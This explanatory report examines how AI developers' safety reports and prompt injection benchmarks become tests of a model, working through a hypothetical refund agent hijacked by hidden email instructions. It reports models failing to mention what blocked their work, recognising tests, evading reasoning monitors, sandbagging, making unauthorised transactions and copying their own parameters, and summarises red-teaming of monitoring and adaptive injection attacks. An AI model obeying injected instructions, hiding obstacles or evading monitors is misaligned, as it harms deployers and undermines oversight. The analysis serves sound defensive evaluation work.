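Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two stages, first to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program and then to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on the first stage on 1 October, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the second on 13 October. Argon's safeguards therefore depended on who was using it, so anyone reading its test results needs to check which version Google tested.

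Google published a model card dated 13 October and a longer safety report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which runs to more than ninety pages. Google DeepMind says on its *Frontier Safety* page that the reports contain the full results and the cards summarise them. In spring 2025, by contrast, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its model card, which was six pages long. Fortune reported then that an AI governance expert had called the card's safety information "meager". Google denied breaking its commitments.

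The report on Argon follows the framework closely. For each kind of misuse, Google describes how the harm could occur, assesses the model against the critical level, reports on external testing and gives its conclusions. Weapons get an additional assessment because they are the only kind of misuse with a tracked level. A separate chapter on loss of control covers stealth and AI research.

The part on AI research shows how Google applies its framework's levels to a particular model. The framework has two critical levels for this area, one for substantially accelerating AI progress and one for automating the work of a whole research team. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, though AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved. On the framework's wording, these findings put Argon below both levels, so it wouldn't need the stronger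 safeguards attached to them.

Under Google's framework, staff can assess a model partly by how fast Google's own research is going, on the grounds that no outsider is likely to put more effort into AI research with the model than Google does. The reasoning is good, but outsiders can't check the resulting assessment because they don't have Google's internal records.

A result can also fall between an alert and a critical level. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archived record of a card that Google published in February 2026, the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but stayed below the critical level. Neither the framework nor this result gives the score that triggers the alert.

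Other omissions result from the framework's scope. In the chapter on misuse safeguards, Google examines the safeguards' coverage and resistance to jailbreaks for cyberattacks and weapons, but includes no equivalent section on manipulation. Even if the chapter reported perfect results, the retailer would still need to do its own testing, because the hidden paragraph in its email was a prompt injection, not a jailbreak.

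Readers may also want to know who the outside testers were. After Google published its Gemini 3 report, it was criticized on the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, for not naming the testers. Named testers could at least confirm the basic facts on the day of release, even if their full reports took longer.

Some outside users may get a model before its model card is published. On 29 October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that Google was offering another model, Carbon, to vetted defenders first. Carbon had scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of cybersecurity skills. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list had no card for Carbon, though it had an entry as recent as 5 November. Restricting a powerful hacking tool to vetted defenders is sensible, but those defenders then have to rely on what Google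 tells them privately.

### What a GPT or Claude system card adds

A system card reports on dangerous capabilities, but many of its other results describe how the model behaves in ordinary work, and these may matter more to the retailer.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) compares two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office tasks. In two tests, however, they more often did not report something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

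That last result matters for a refund agent because if the agent can't find an order record and doesn't mention it, staff may approve a refund that nobody has checked. OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, greatly reduced these omissions. Those instructions are part of Codex, not the model, so a retailer that builds its own agent on the model would have to write similar instructions and test whether they work there.

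According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, so this finding weakens the good results in OpenAI's system card. Google's report on Argon also discusses whether the model noticed its weapons-related tests or deliberately did badly in them.

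A detailed system card can still leave the release decision hard to follow. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared cards from several companies and found that readers could only partly trace how the evidence led to a release. Some of the most important evidence stays inside the company. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a review of an Anthropic card, judged that Anthropic was right to release the model with ASL-3 safeguards, but that its process was breaking down and wasn't on track to get the next major model right. If so, the process contributed less to the good decision than the card suggests.

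### Behaviour specifications

A behaviour specification describes how a developer wants its models to act. It might cover, for example, whether a model should be frank about a mistake. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's similar document is called Claude's constitution. Developers often publish these alongside their safety frameworks, which instead cover whether a model is too dangerous to release without more protection.

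OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend. Within limits set by OpenAI, a model should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of that intent. The other values are honesty and transparency, human agency, care, and minimising harm. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgment for situations that no instruction covers.

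The specification doesn't set a level of danger that would stop a release. A model could follow it almost perfectly and still be capable enough in biology to need strict safeguards. Conversely, when the retailer's agent follows the stranger's hidden paragraph, it fails to do what the retailer intended, but it shows no dangerous capability and crosses no threshold in a safety framework.

A specification can still be the basis for a test. The retailer could take a sentence about honesty, write fifty tasks in which an order record is missing, and count how often the agent reports that the record is missing. To turn the count into a standard, the retailer would have to decide how often the agent could fail to do so.

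### Marking their own work

Developers are well placed to write these standards because they know their models best. They have the trained parameters, unreleased versions and records of how their own staff use the models. For example, only Google can easily measure whether AI is speeding up its own research.

Tests also have to change quickly, because old tests become inadequate for new models. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. It also published or updated fifteen model cards in the Gemini family between January and October 2026, while NIST's first AI overlay remained unfinished.

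The objection is that the same company chooses the threshold, designs the test, interprets the result and decides whether to release the model, and it earns money from a release. Even an honest team may examine a bad result more sceptically than a good one when it is under pressure to release.

Developers' knowledge and speed are good reasons for them to design and run the tests, but weaker reasons for them to be the only judges, because a company can give outsiders access to what it knows, as some have done for recent reviews.

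Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR examined this claim in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, though mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

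METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct for July, then, but its main support will disappear as the models improve. Readers would have had trouble seeing this from the public report alone.

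Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders more regular access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

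The comparison with bank examiners makes these assessors sound somewhat more independent and powerful than they are. A bank doesn't choose its regulator, and the regulator can order it to change what it does. The companies invited these assessors, and they still decide for themselves whether to release a model.

Even so, this kind of access can have practical results. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways an agent could avoid being monitored. When the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. A model's published test results probably wouldn't have revealed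 this gap, because it was in the company's own operations.

Readers still have to take some of the assessors' conclusions on trust. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason, but it means the public cannot check METR's published estimate.

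## How a general requirement becomes a test of one model

Google's control on adversarial training and testing is a single sentence that calls for techniques to make models robust to hostile inputs in the context of the applications that use them. Google lists it against five risks, including prompt injection. Before anyone can report a result such as "two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts", someone has to make a series of choices, and Google's wording specifies almost none of them.

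### From the wording to a test

The control covers training and testing. For training, Google DeepMind (2025) had an automated attacker write hidden instructions designed to extract sensitive information. It then fine-tuned Gemini on realistic scenarios containing these instructions, to teach it to ignore them and do what the user had asked. Google DeepMind reported that this lowered the attack success rate without significantly harming performance on normal tasks.

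Testing a model starts with choosing a threat. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attacker wants sensitive information from a user's conversation but hasn't seen the conversation. The same hidden text therefore has to work in many different conversations, which is harder than getting the model to misbehave in some general way. Google creates the attacks automatically. In one method, an attacking model generates text, gets a score from the system under attack and uses the score to improve the next attempt. Google then measures how often the finished attacks succeed across varied conversations.

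This is a sensible test for leaks, but it provides little evidence about how the model handles refunds. A model that has learned to protect passport numbers might still put a stranger's account number in a refund request, because nothing confidential leaves the company.

The table compares Google's wording with a test that Anthropic reported in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, a model it offers to the public. The last column shows what the retailer might choose for its refund agent.

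| Choice | Google's control | Anthropic's coding test | A test of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hostile inputs | Hidden instructions that redirect a coding agent | An email that changes where a refund goes |
| Test set | Not specified | 40 scenarios | Emails like the retailer's own, including harmless ones |
| Attacker | Not specified | An automated attacker that had trained on the same scenarios | Staff, a security firm or an automated tool |
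| Attempts | Not specified | 200 per scenario | As many emails as a stranger could send unnoticed |
| Safeguards | Not specified | One run with extra filters and one without | Everything that will run in the real product |
| Success | Not specified | The agent follows the hidden instruction | Money reaches the wrong account |
| Pass mark | Not specified | None stated | The retailer's decision |

The test includes harmless emails because an agent could resist every attack by refusing every refund. The retailer also needs to know how many honest customers the agent turns away.

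### Choosing the attacker

The choice of attacker can change the result more than the choice of model. OpenAI compared its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with human testers on the same prompt injection scenarios. GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the humans succeeded in 13%. A company that had used only the human testers could have truthfully reported that its model resisted attack in most scenarios.

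Whether the attacker can adapt also matters. A fixed set of known attacks is easy to run and repeat, but Anthropic warns that it can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist familiar attacks and fail against new ones. It cites *The attacker moves second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues on adaptive attacks that got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Google DeepMind had a similar experience with Gemini, where baseline defences greatly reduced the success of basic attacks but did less well against adaptive ones, according to SecurityBrief. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how the company responded by continually testing Gemini with adaptive attacks.

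Anthropic's coding test shows how much the attacker's strength can change the result. The test used Shade, an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. Without extra filters, the original version succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded 56.87% of the time with the same scenarios and number of attempts.

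Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a useful stress test but not a realistic threat, because it had practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and they risk detection if they keep trying. That is a fair point, but the original test was also lenient in one way, because Gray Swan had trained its attacker against earlier Claude models and didn't retrain it for Fable 5.1.

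If no attack succeeds in a test, the attacks may only have been weak. The security company PromptArmor describes *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but if its claim is right, anyone relying on the other benchmarks would have thought Carbon was immune.

### Results from 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported results from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injections. Gray Swan built the benchmark by running public competitions and keeping about 1,800 attacks that worked well across different models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, helped create the benchmark. The attackers' goals include unauthorised payments, so this benchmark is closer to the retailer's problem than Google's test for leaks is.

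The other results in the table are for Fable 5.1 in particular settings. "Filters" means safeguards specifically against prompt injection. Where the table gives two results, the first is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the second is the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Test | Attempts per scenario | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
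| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 4.8% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not reported | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, original Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
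| Claude Fable 5.1 | Operating a computer, Shade attacker | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Web browser, attacks developed on an older model | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The safest comparison is between models on the same benchmark. Fable 5.1 did better than GPT-6 Astra even though Astra had its safeguards on and Fable lacked its injection filters. The two attack sets differed slightly, with 1,804 attacks for Anthropic and 1,810 for OpenAI, but this is unlikely to explain the gap. Astra was a large improvement on OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 27.0%.

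The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own test, measured per query. If the remaining 0.21% applied independently to each of 15 attempts, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of at least one success. Gray Swan's figure for 15 attempts was nearly three times as high. The two tests used different attacks, so both figures could be right, but a customer who saw only "99.79%" would probably expect too much protection.

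The result also depends on whether the test counts attempts or scenarios. In the original coding test, Anthropic could report that about 9% of attempts succeeded, or that an attack eventually succeeded in about 78% of scenarios. The rate per attempt is more useful for estimating how many attacks will get through, and the rate per scenario for judging whether an attacker who keeps trying will succeed at all.

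Results for one setting don't transfer well to another, or even to the same setting a few months later. In February 2026, Anthropic reported on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat noted that attacks on it in a constrained coding environment failed every time over 200 attempts, while a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. The order was reversed for Fable 5.1, which was more vulnerable when coding than when operating a computer. By September, a retailer still relying on the February results would have wrongly treated coding as the safer setting.

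### Which model took the test?

The reversal came from Fable 5.1's filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests. When a filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. The coding attacks set off these filters constantly, and in the original test Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Anthropic found that every successful attack in both coding tests came through Opus 4.8.

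The 9.26% and 56.87% therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8, although they are reported as Fable 5.1's results. They are still the right figures for a customer who uses Fable for coding, because that customer would get the same substitution. They are close to useless for judging how robust Fable itself is. Fable's direct answers aren't a clean measure of that either, because the filters determined which requests it answered, and those may have been the easier ones.

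A safety filter meant to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks weakened security by passing the work to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. The substitution did no measurable harm on the Gray Swan benchmark, so the problem isn't universal.

The refund agent's requests would probably trigger the cybersecurity filter less often than coding tasks do, but the retailer can't be sure without testing its own emails. It should also ask which model answers when a request triggers a filter.

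### Mistakes without an attacker

OpenAI also tested whether its models take unwanted actions in realistic office software, such as email and sales systems. The tasks involved no attacker and could all be done safely, but they contained traps, including ambiguous instructions and records that were easy to confuse.

Without further instructions, GPT-6 Astra produced unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests. The rate fell to 4.3% when OpenAI gave it a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user for approval. The same kind of policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate much more, from 38.0% to 7.4%.

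These rates come from deliberately difficult tasks, so a retailer wouldn't necessarily lose one refund in 25. But they show why a good injection score isn't enough for an agent that handles money, and that a few paragraphs of instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Sol with the policy came close to Astra without it. OpenAI provides the policy to its users by default, but a retailer's own agent may lack it, as with the Codex instructions.

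### The pass mark and the release

Once a model has been measured, somebody has to decide whether the result is good enough. In a separate control called product governance, Google asks companies to validate that their models and products meet the established security and privacy requirements. Google doesn't specify those requirements, so the threshold for an acceptable result still has to come from elsewhere.

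Anthropic and OpenAI compare a new model's prompt injection results with those of earlier models, but neither gives a maximum attack success rate above which it would have held the model back. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 even though it did worse than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 against the original Shade attacker in coding. That may well have been reasonable, since Fable 5.1 was better at many other things and Anthropic's products add filters. But a reader can't tell whether an attack success rate of 20% or 50% with filters on would have delayed the release.

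Comparing a model with its predecessor is a weak substitute for a pass mark. A model can improve on a bad predecessor and still be unsafe for a given job, as GPT-5.6 Sol's 38% rate of unauthorised transactions suggests. The comparison also can't cover what the customer will connect to the model.

### The refund agent and the one-percent model

Suppose the retailer reads that attacks on its model succeed 1% of the time, and a thief sends its agent 100 emails. If each email has an independent 1% chance of hijacking the agent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

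1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The retailer then adds a permission check to the payment function, and the check stops 95% of the hijacked requests. If it does so independently of everything else, each email has a chance of 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%, of stealing money. The chance of at least one theft in 100 emails is now

1 − 0.9995^100 ≈ 5%.

Both calculations use the same model. The 63% applies to a system with no check and the 5% to a system with one, so neither figure is the model's own risk. Even the original 1% depends on the attacker, the scenarios, the system prompt and whatever filters were running.

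The assumption that attempts succeed independently matters a lot here, and the evidence suggests that it's often false. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported success rates for strong attacks on an earlier Claude model. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%.

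The coding test of Fable 5.1 shows the same pattern. Attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on average. If that rate had applied to every scenario, 200 independent attempts at each would almost certainly have broken all 40, but nine were never broken. The average doesn't show how much easier some scenarios were to break than others.

Suppose 2% of agents fall for half of all attacks and the other 98% never fall for any. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 emails would break only about 2% of the agents, compared with 63% if each email independently had a 1% chance of breaking any agent. That lower figure would reassure an insurer covering thousands of retailers, but it is less comforting to a single retailer, which doesn't know which group its agent is in. If its agent is in the vulnerable 2%, the thief will probably succeed by the second or third email.

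Independence can also fail in the other direction when attackers learn from earlier attempts. A thief can use the agent's reply to write a better email, so the hundredth attempt may be much more dangerous than the first.

The permission check has a similar problem. Suppose it allows refunds only to the card that paid for the order. It then stops every request to send money to a new account, and those might make up 95% of the hijacks in a test. The other 5% might be requests to refund the thief's own card for a parcel that arrived safely, which the check always allows. A thief who works this out will send only that kind of email, so the check will stop none of them and the chance of at least one theft will return to 63%. But the thief has to place a real order first and can't steal more than it cost.

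Similarly, Anthropic's filters for injected instructions cut the success rate of attempts by the stronger Shade attacker in coding from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. An attacker would need more attempts, which helps if someone is watching for repeated ones, but the filters would hardly stop an attacker who could keep trying without consequence.

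### Defences around the model

The card rule is enforced by ordinary software, so unlike a filter that guesses, it has no success rate against payments to a stranger's account. The payment function can't make them, however persuasive the email is. The rule fails only where it doesn't apply or the programmers made a mistake.

Google uses several defences of this kind, which it calls deterministic, in Workspace, its office software. They include user confirmation, cleaning of web addresses, and policies on which tools an agent may use one after another. A central policy engine manages them, and staff can respond to a new attack by changing the configuration, without retraining a model. For the retailer, a rule on combining tools might stop the agent from issuing a refund in a session where it has read an email from an unknown address.

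Anthropic's auto mode combines a layer that inspects text before the model acts on it with one that blocks dangerous actions by the agent. In the browser test, auto mode reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 29 to none. The result is encouraging, but the attackers had developed their attacks on an older model and reused them, so someone who could practise against auto mode might do better.

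The absence of successful attacks in the browser test's 1,100 attempts is also weaker evidence than it appears. By a common rule of thumb, if no attack succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 0.27% here. At that rate, 100 attempts would have roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one success. Willison (2026) made a similar point about an assistant that had resisted 6,000 attempts. He accepted that better training makes these attacks much harder, but still advised against using a system in which a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

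The same arithmetic lets the retailer work backwards from a pass mark. If it will accept at most a 1% chance of any theft in 100 hostile emails, each email must have less than about a 0.01% chance of succeeding. To show this by testing the whole agent, the retailer would need about 30,000 attempts without a theft. If it had good reason to believe that its permission check independently stopped 95% of hijacks, it would only need to show that the model is hijacked in less than 0.2% of attempts, which takes about 1,500 attempts without a hijack. For most retailers, limiting what the agent can pay out would be cheaper than proving that nobody can fool the model.

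### What a deployer can take from a published score

A published score is good evidence for choosing between models if the same test was run on each model under similar conditions. A high score for the attacker also proves that attacks can succeed, so the retailer should plan for its agent being hijacked. A detailed report shows which settings the developer tested. If customer email isn't among them, the retailer has to test it itself.

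To estimate the probability of a theft, the retailer needs to test the finished agent with its own instructions, tools and permission checks in place, because the score doesn't measure that probability. OpenAI ran this kind of test with GPT-Red, which attacked an AI-powered vending machine in the company's office without full knowledge of the model or the software around it. A retailer could similarly ask a security firm to attack a copy of its refund agent, using fake money.

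Scores also go out of date quickly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 ten weeks after Anthropic reported these results. A retailer that switches to the new model should repeat its tests, even if the new model is better on average, because the change might affect how the agent interprets the retailer's instructions or how often a filter passes the agent's work to another model.

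### Counting the gaps in a framework

The share of known risks that a general framework covers depends on what counts as covered. Google's list names prompt injection and gives controls against it, but doesn't set a pass mark, so it covers that risk only if a pass mark isn't required.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, offers a better basis for counting. It argues that a security standard has to settle which components need protection, what threatens them, and how much protection is adequate for each one in its context. Google's control covers the first two reasonably well but doesn't settle the third. The agenda also calls for specifications that organisations can measure and apply consistently.

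Even on this basis, a single percentage would be misleading. A framework with 50 minor omissions could be safer to follow than one that left out permissions for agents. Some omissions, such as the missing pass marks, may be sensible. A useful study would have to weigh each gap by the harm it could cause and explain whether another document, such as a system card or contract, was supposed to fill it.

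### NIST's missing link for developers

NIST has proposed filling one such gap for model developers. Many organisations already use its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls, but its advice for model developers is in other documents. SP 800-218A covers secure software development for generative AI and powerful general-purpose models, and identifies which parts of a model are critical for security. The draft AI 800-1 covers how developers can manage the risk that people will misuse their models.

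The planned mapping would connect the numbered controls in the catalogue to the practices in these two documents. A government agency that requires a certain control could then look up what a model developer should do to meet it. The developer could use its existing security procedures instead of creating new ones for AI.

The mapping doesn't seem to exist yet. NIST's description of the project, last updated in January 2026, says only that such a mapping "can benefit" developers and that producing it depends on available resources.

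The mapping would also not define a test. A developer could use it to see which development practice corresponds to a control on security testing, but would still have to choose the attacker, the number of attempts and the acceptable result. NIST has some of the expertise needed to make these choices, because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the draft on misuse and helped create the Gray Swan benchmark. If NIST named that benchmark or a similar one in its guidance for the relevant control, agencies could at least ask every developer for a result from the same test.

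## Whether security and safety are one subject or two

The retailer's agent might send money to the wrong person because a thief hid instructions in an email, or because the agent misread an order number. Prompt injection benchmarks measure only the first risk, while OpenAI's tests of unwanted actions in office software measure only the second. Researchers disagree about whether one standard should cover both. The better arguments are for testing the two risks separately but choosing safeguards with both in mind.

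### The argument for separation

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent. Safety deals with unintended harm, such as from software bugs or badly specified goals, and security deals with deliberate attacks. The paper's example is a message from Alice to Bob. If noise on the line might garble the message, Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, which Bob recalculates to see whether anything changed. But an eavesdropper, Eve, could alter the message and attach a new checksum. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she calculates with a key that only she and Bob have.

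The full argument is that security presupposes an adversary and safety doesn't, so they need different tests and different experts, and therefore separate standards.

The claim that safety and security need different tests is well supported. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, explain that accidents tend to happen at fairly stable rates, which testers can estimate from a large sample. Attackers look for a rare input that causes a failure and then use it repeatedly. Suppose the refund agent gets 1,000 emails a day, and one in a million confuses it. It would fail by accident about once every three years, but a thief who found the right wording could make it fail every day.

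The difference can also be written as two formulas. Let *L*(*θ*, *x*) be the loss when a model with parameters *θ* receives input *x*. Safety training usually minimises the average loss over *D*, the inputs that developers expect:

min over *θ* of E[*L*(*θ*, *x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*.

Security work minimises the worst loss that an attacker can cause by choosing from *A*, the inputs available to that attacker:

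min over *θ* of max *L*(*θ*, *x*), with *x* in *A*.

A model can do well on safety and badly on security, or the reverse. Qi and colleagues point out that safety training may greatly reduce accidental harm even if jailbreaks defeat it. Someone who judged the training only by the worst case might discard an inexpensive and useful safeguard.

Experience in other fields also gives some support for treating security and safety as separate subjects. Medical device makers in the US already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. In nuclear cooperation, the US often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. AI developers have a similar problem. They can safely publish how often an agent misreads order numbers, but publishing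 a working prompt injection would help attackers.

### Problems with the argument

Researchers disagree on where to draw the line between safety and security. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes the two by the direction of harm. Safety protects the surroundings from the system, and security protects the system from its surroundings. The table applies both definitions to five events.

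| Event | By intent (Lin and colleagues) | By direction of harm (Khlaaf) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email redirects a refund | Security | Security, then safety once the agent pays the thief |
| The agent misreads an order number | Safety | Safety |
| A customer uses a jailbreak to learn how to make a poison | Security | Mostly safety |
| A spy steals a model's parameters | Security | Security |
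| A model copies its own parameters to an outside server, with nobody directing it | Safety | Unclear |

The definitions also lead to different methods. Khlaaf argues that a safety assessment can include threat modelling, or working out who might attack a system and how. But threat modelling alone isn't suited to finding harm that a system does while working as its designers intended.

Safety also sometimes has an adversary. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) notes that a rogue model, like an attacker, can act differently in a test than in real use. Its average test result then reveals little about its behaviour elsewhere, and safety researchers have to borrow methods from security. The paper also compares the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Safety and security experts can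 therefore learn a good deal from each other.

Some security specialists already treat the model as a possible attacker. *AI Security Priorities* ranks threat modelling for "AI self-attacks" fifth among the most cost-effective projects in the field. In these attacks, an AI system targets the infrastructure that hosts it.

Finally, different tests don't require different standards, because one standard can contain both an average-case test and a worst-case test. Lin and colleagues distinguish security from safety as firmly as anyone, but they recommend a single risk management framework for both, with teams that include experts in each.

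### The argument for integration

The argument for integration also has three premises: the same failure can have a security cause or a safety cause, the same control can stop both, and if different teams are responsible for the two causes, each may assume that the other has dealt with the problem.

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that AI systems can misbehave badly without an adversary, and that attackers can also construct inputs to get the results they want. The right repair still depends on the cause. Clearer order records, for example, might prevent a misreading but wouldn't stop a thief.

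Some controls limit the harm from both attacks and an agent's own mistakes, while others don't. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends treating the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats a program, and enforcing security outside it. For an agent that issues refunds, a cap on refund size works this way and limits the loss from either cause. A rule that refunds go only to the original card is less complete, because if the agent misreads the order number, the rule still allows a refund to the card that paid for the wrong order. An injection filter doesn't help with that mistake either, because no injection occurred.

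Similarly, Alice and Bob's authentication code reveals accidental changes, because a garbled message won't match its code, so this security tool also works as a checksum. But it can't repair the message. If the line is noisy enough, Bob will reject one message after another, and Alice would do better to add an error-correcting code, which lets him reconstruct the original. Likewise, strict checks on refunds can stop bad payments whether an attack or a mistake caused them, but if the agent makes many mistakes, customers will be left waiting for their money.

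Splitting ownership of security and safety leaves gaps. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter, for example, passed coding work to a model that was easier to hijack. But merging the subjects can leave gaps too. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model and found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of which addressed AI security. A word count is crude evidence, but it suggests that security can be overlooked in a document about safety.

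The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) of a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus, but acknowledged that a new name might change nothing. Whichever name an organisation uses, it should list accidents and attacks separately and put someone in charge of each.

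### Documents that separate the subjects and documents that join them

NIST's planned control overlays deal with security. They aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, which roughly means keeping information secret, unaltered and accessible. NIST covers safety in its AI Risk Management Framework, which lists "safe" and "secure" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. This division works if an organisation uses both documents, but a retailer that adopted only the agent overlay might get good controls against thieves and little help with the agent's own mistakes.

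Cisco, which sells networking and security products, has tried to combine the two subjects. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use and other attacks. It defines safety as helping to ensure that AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values.

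The framework has two main parts. One lists 19 goals an attacker might have, with 40 techniques and 112 more specific variants. The other lists 25 kinds of harmful content, including hate speech, malware and unauthorised medical advice. Chang and colleagues recommend testing the two together, for example by checking whether various jailbreaks can produce each kind of content. This is the framework's most useful idea, because a jailbreak that fails to produce malware may still produce medical advice from the same model.

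Chang and colleagues also compare Cisco's framework with others on seven points, including content safety and supply chains. They chose the points, so it is unsurprising that only their framework gets a "yes" on all seven. The framework combines attacks with harmful content more successfully than it combines attacks with accidents. For example, a refund issued because of a misread order number involves no attacker and isn't harmful content, so it doesn't fit well in either part of the framework.

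The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers both subjects in one chapter, "Safety and Security". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also requires both protection for a model's parameters and safeguards on its use. Both documents deal with the most capable models, and stealing one could undo the safety work.

### A jailbreak by a paying customer

The customer who used a role-play to get instructions for making a poison might have a genuine account and pay the AI company directly for access to the model. Ordinary access controls would find nothing wrong, because the customer wouldn't have broken into anything or taken anyone else's data.

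From a security perspective, a successful jailbreak is a failure even if the model's answer is harmless, because the model's refusals are a protection that ought to hold. Qi and colleagues describe critics who find the bomb-making instructions from jailbroken models too naive and impractical to be dangerous. But studying these attacks now prepares developers for models whose answers will be more dangerous.

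Security and safety evaluations measure different things. A jailbreak might work on one model in one of ten attempts but produce only facts from a school textbook, and work on another in one of a thousand attempts but produce a usable recipe for a dangerous chemical. The second model has the lower attack success rate, but the first is probably safer to release. A developer needs security specialists to measure how easily the refusals break and chemists to judge how dangerous the output is.

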